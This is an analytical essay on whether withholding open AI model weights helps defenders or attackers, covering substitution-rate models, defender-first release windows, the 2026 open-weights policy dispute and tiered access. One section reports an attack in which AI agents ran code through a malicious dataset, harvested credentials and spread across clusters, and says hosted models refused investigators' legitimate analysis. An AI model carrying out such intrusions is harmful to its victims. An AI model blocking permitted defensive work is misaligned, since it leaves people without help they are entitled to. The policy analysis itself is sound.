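The second version of premise 3 is about rules that stop laboratories from publishing weights but still let them train models. This version holds if such rules hinder hidden developers less than they hinder the people defending against them, which depends on how easily each side can get a comparable model elsewhere.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked more broadly whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. One factor they consider is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Among attackers, publication therefore most helps those who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Other factors include whether defenders can absorb the knowledge and whether an adequate fix exists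 that they can put in place.

Security researchers have had a similar argument for decades. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two camps. One publishes software flaws openly to force companies to act. The other tells the company privately and publishes once the company has had time to write a patch. Both camps publish in the end, because a patch can usually close the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying that conclusion to AI, where there may be nothing to patch. For example, if a published method helps people write convincing fraudulent emails, the weakness is in the people who read them rather than in software.

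### Who finds a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, quantifies two of these factors. In its scenario, a laboratory withholds the weights of a model that is useful for both attack and defence. "Sophisticated adversaries", such as state agencies and well-funded criminal groups, look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. Ordinary defenders also look for a substitute, but they have less money and fewer ways to get one.

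Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, $\lambda$, so the chance of having one after $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Commey's starting values, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders. These rates imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

| Group | Have a substitute after one year | Newly equipped by immediate release |
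|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |

If the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, everyone has the model, but 61% of the adversaries would have had something similar within the year anyway. After one year, release has therefore newly equipped a larger share of defenders than of adversaries. Commey proves that, in general, withholding favours whichever group finds substitutes faster. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, the result reverses, and release newly equips 82% of the adversaries and 22% of the defenders.

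The model assumes that the two groups search independently, which is hard to accept because both can download a comparable model on the day another company publishes it. Suppose that such releases account for the defenders' entire rate of 0.70, and that adversaries have the same 0.70 plus 0.25 from theft and other private routes (the split is invented). The percentages in the table stay the same, but the two groups now get their substitute together about three times out of four, and adversaries get it first the rest of the time. If every company stopped publishing, defenders would have no route left, while 22% of adversaries would still find a substitute within a year. On these numbers, withholding by one country delays either side only a little as long as others publish, and a worldwide ban delays both much more.

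### Attackers with no other route

None of this shows that release is better. Commey separately counts a second group of attackers, opportunists who lack the skill or money to find a substitute. Release gives nearly all of them a model that withholding would keep from them.

How much damage attackers would do is uncertain. Happe and colleagues think AI hacking agents favour attackers in the short term, because running an attack now takes much less skill. In July 2026 a security company documented a ransomware operation described as the first carried out entirely by a language model. Happe and colleagues also reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, and found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar work and rarely for new kinds of attack. They base their short-term conclusion on cost and skill, and have no count of attacks to support it.

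Release is also permanent, so uncertainty itself is a reason to wait.

Commey's formulas allow a rough comparison of these costs with the benefits. The model discounts the future at 0.35 a year, which makes harm a year away count about 30% less than harm today. Over the whole future, withholding then removes this share of a group's discounted time with the capability:

$$\frac{0.35}{\lambda + 0.35}$$

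That is 27% for adversaries and 33% for defenders. In the simplest version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability, release is better only if its other effects have a net benefit greater than 27% of the harm that sophisticated adversaries could do with the AI model. Those effects are the gains to defenders and ordinary users, minus the harm from opportunists' misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. If opportunists do enough damage to make the net effect negative, withholding is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

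The two groups of attackers correspond fairly well to two of the hidden developers in this debate. A secret state programme is a sophisticated adversary and may already have a model as good as the withheld one. If so, withholding the model deprives defenders of a tool without hindering the state, and can be justified only by the harm it prevents elsewhere. A small criminal gang is closer to an opportunist, and withholding works on it until another laboratory publishes an equivalent model. For this kind of rule, premise 3 is plausible about states and mostly wrong about gangs.

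Commey's model concerns the use of a finished capability, but a hidden state project may also want the weights as a base for further training, as DeepSeek used V3-Base to make R1. A substitute that is good enough for finding software flaws may be a worse starting point for building the next model, so withholding the weights could hinder a state programme more than these numbers indicate.

### A head start for chosen defenders

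Laboratories can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Anthropic took the first of these steps with Project Glasswing. The selected defenders get a real head start only if they have protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Let $m$ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, $s$ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and $t$ the length of the window in years. The chance that a defender finishes at around time $x$ is proportional to $me^{-mx}$, and the chance that the adversary still has nothing at that time is $e^{-sx}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

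$$\int_0^t m e^{-mx} e^{-sx}\,dx = \frac{m}{m+s}\left(1 - e^{-(m+s)t}\right)$$

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so that $m = 2$, and the window also lasts six months. With $s = 0.95$, the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.77, so the chance of success is about 52%. Commey's starting value of $m = 2.5$ raises that chance to 60%.

| Defenders' average deployment time | Window | Chance of a real head start |
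|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 64% |
| 6 months | Unlimited | 68% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 2 years | 6 months | 18% |

Doubling the window from six months to twelve adds 12 percentage points, while halving the deployment time adds 22. Funding for testing and installing patches might therefore do more good than a longer embargo. For the hospital that takes two years to update its machines (last row), even an unlimited window would raise the chance only to 34%.

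In practice, the gap between announcing a model and releasing its weights has varied widely. OpenAI took 264 days to release the largest version of GPT-2, which it announced in 2019, while Moonshot took eleven days for Kimi K3. An eleven-day window would give the six-month defenders about a 6% chance, and nobody had an exclusive head start with K3 because Moonshot opened hosted access to the public on the first day.

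The formula is also optimistic in that it leaves out the possibility that a chosen recipient leaks the model or that a defence fails.

### How the ranking depends on the assumptions

Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a defender-first window followed by release, immediate release with safeguards built into the model, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. With the starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, followed closely by immediate release with safeguards, then controlled access and finally minimally restricted release. This window is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

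There is a gap between the two kinds of immediate release even though anyone competent can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always do, but in the starting values, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders only 13% less effective. If those guesses are about right, safeguards are still worth including.

To see how much the ranking depends on such guesses, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. The next table shows how often controlled access ranked first when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

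| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Risk of a serious failure in the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

In Commey's model, the speed of substitution matters less than the harm opportunists do or the everyday benefits of access, although most arguments about delay concern that speed. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access wins 32.3% of the time, almost as often as release with safeguards at 33.4%. Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most, such as how long a capable adversary takes to find a substitute or how many attackers only a public release would enable. The model can help two people in this argument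 work out what they disagree about, but a government could not use it to pick a policy.

When Commey added a delay between downloading weights and using them effectively, immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders got the model working sooner than adversaries did. This matters for the largest open models, because a state has enough chips to run Kimi K3 and a hospital does not, though the hospital could pay a hosting company to run it.

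### The Hugging Face response

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of defenders finding a closed model unusable and an open one adequate. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran its own code on one of the company's processing machines. The attacking agents then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's own AI monitoring helped detect the attack.

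To reconstruct the attack, the security team had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which it first sent to leading models through commercial interfaces. The records contained many real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the company later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

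The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the passwords in it never left the company.

Advocates of open models cited this at once. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to spread them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, concluded that America should not limit its models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face was more careful in its own report, saying that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines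 before an attack.

The case seems to support giving defenders model weights they can run, which is a narrower step than releasing them to everyone. A filter failed, and a provider could fix that without publishing any weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified investigators, with secure logs and a review afterwards. Another option is for critical organisations to host a private model themselves, which would also keep their data in-house.

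The attack came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards, so neither a ban on open weights nor a policy of publishing everything would have prevented it. This is also a single case, and GLM-5.2's exact contribution is unknown because nobody ran the other models on the same records under comparable conditions.

The episode weakens premise 4 a little. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier, but it was good enough to investigate an attack by a leading laboratory's unreleased system, because reading logs after an attack is easier than carrying one out.

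### The dispute of July 2026

Hugging Face published its report on July 16, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Within days, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the American government to effectively ban foreign open models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence.

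The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. By August 3 more than 270 had signed, including Google and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's version (2026).

Much of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. On security, it concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that many outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer missed.

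That last argument relies on the history of open-source software, and the comparison is only partly convincing. Programmers can find flaws in source code by reading it, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights. Flaws that outsiders find in an open model are also harder to fix, because the developer can publish a better version but the old one stays in circulation, and an attacker has no reason to update.

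Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement on open weights, which Anthropic published, that the company had never called for a ban. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

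He disagrees with the letter about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In his main example, from biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. This is the same point Shevlane and Dafoe make about fixes. The letter's argument is somewhat persuasive in computer security, where a defender with the same model can often find and repair the flaw, but it is much weaker where the defence depends on factories and clinics.

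Amodei asked for three things instead of a ban: tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree to them.

In Commey's terms, the first two measures are meant to lower the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. If they halved it, to 0.475 a year, only 38% of adversaries would have a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of defenders, and withholding would favour the defenders. However, the same measures would slow the Chinese laboratories whose open models many defenders rely on, so the defenders' rate would fall as well. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would be worse, because it would lower only the defenders' rate. If it halved that rate,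 30% of defenders would have a substitute after a year, compared with 61% of adversaries.

Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder noted that most of the signatories have business interests in open models, and that many want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports accusations, including from Sacks, that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. Neither motive is a reliable guide to the public interest, Commey's paper explains, because a company that sells access profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, and a company that gains from a popular open model does not bear the harm from its misuse.

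The American government has not so far restricted the release or use of open models. In August the White House showed companies its framework for testing new models before release. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, relayed American reports that the voluntary tests cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leave out American open-weight ones, at least at first. This is odd on safety grounds, since a company can still fix or withdraw a closed model after release. In November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, but had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

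### Whether restriction pushes activity out of sight

Another objection to withholding open models comes from Gomes (2026), who argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict them without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less than before.

Gomes is most concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only way to use advanced AI without sending data abroad. Defenders in those countries would lose most from a ban on open models because they have the fewest alternatives.

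The evidence that restrictions lead people to act covertly is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples, which involve hardware limits and workplace rules, make it plausible that people evade restrictions they dislike, but they do not show that anyone has started a covert AI project because a laboratory withheld its model weights.

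The argument also fits some developers better than others. A university or company that uses open models publicly might well move somewhere less visible after a ban. A secret state programme is already hidden, so a ban cannot drive it into hiding, but it could make the programme harder to find. If thousands of ordinary users were running forbidden models on rented or smuggled chips, investigators would have more trouble picking out the one dangerous group.

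Gomes would rather put the controls in the chips. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in periodically with an authority, and the most capable models would run only on approved hardware. This could leave open models available while making large secret projects harder to run. But Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use would work for years without these controls. Manufacturers and governments would also have to agree to the controls first. A gang running a small model on ordinary graphics cards would probably not be affected.

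### Tiered release

Several proposals offer options between releasing a model fully and withholding it. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay fully open. For a model that crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, developers could let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they use the model without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

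Other schemes give users of a hosted model different levels of access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlines a sample three-level scheme for computer security. Makers of operating systems and security products would get the model with minimal safeguards, smaller trusted organisations would get partial access, and everyone else would get a version that restricts hacking work. More defenders could move up over time. OpenAI already runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks users' identities before allowing riskier security work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software.

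A scheme like this could have spared Hugging Face its trouble with filters if the company had signed up before the attack, but the attack data would still have left Hugging Face's own machines. The provider also decides who counts as a defender, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used library may find it harder to qualify than a bank would.

Some open-weight developers accept that their models need extra caution. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* jointly for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used. They list incident response among the benefits of open weights, but also reason that a developer who cannot monitor or withdraw a model after release should set lower danger thresholds than the developer of a closed model. This position is notable because Z.ai has strong commercial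 reasons to play down the difference. However, the framework is guidance, and a rival can publish a similar model without following it.

In tiers that hand over weights, a single leak can also make the model permanently public. If 50 research groups hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40%. Hosted tiers avoid this risk as long as the provider's own security holds, but defenders must be able to reach the service when they need it.
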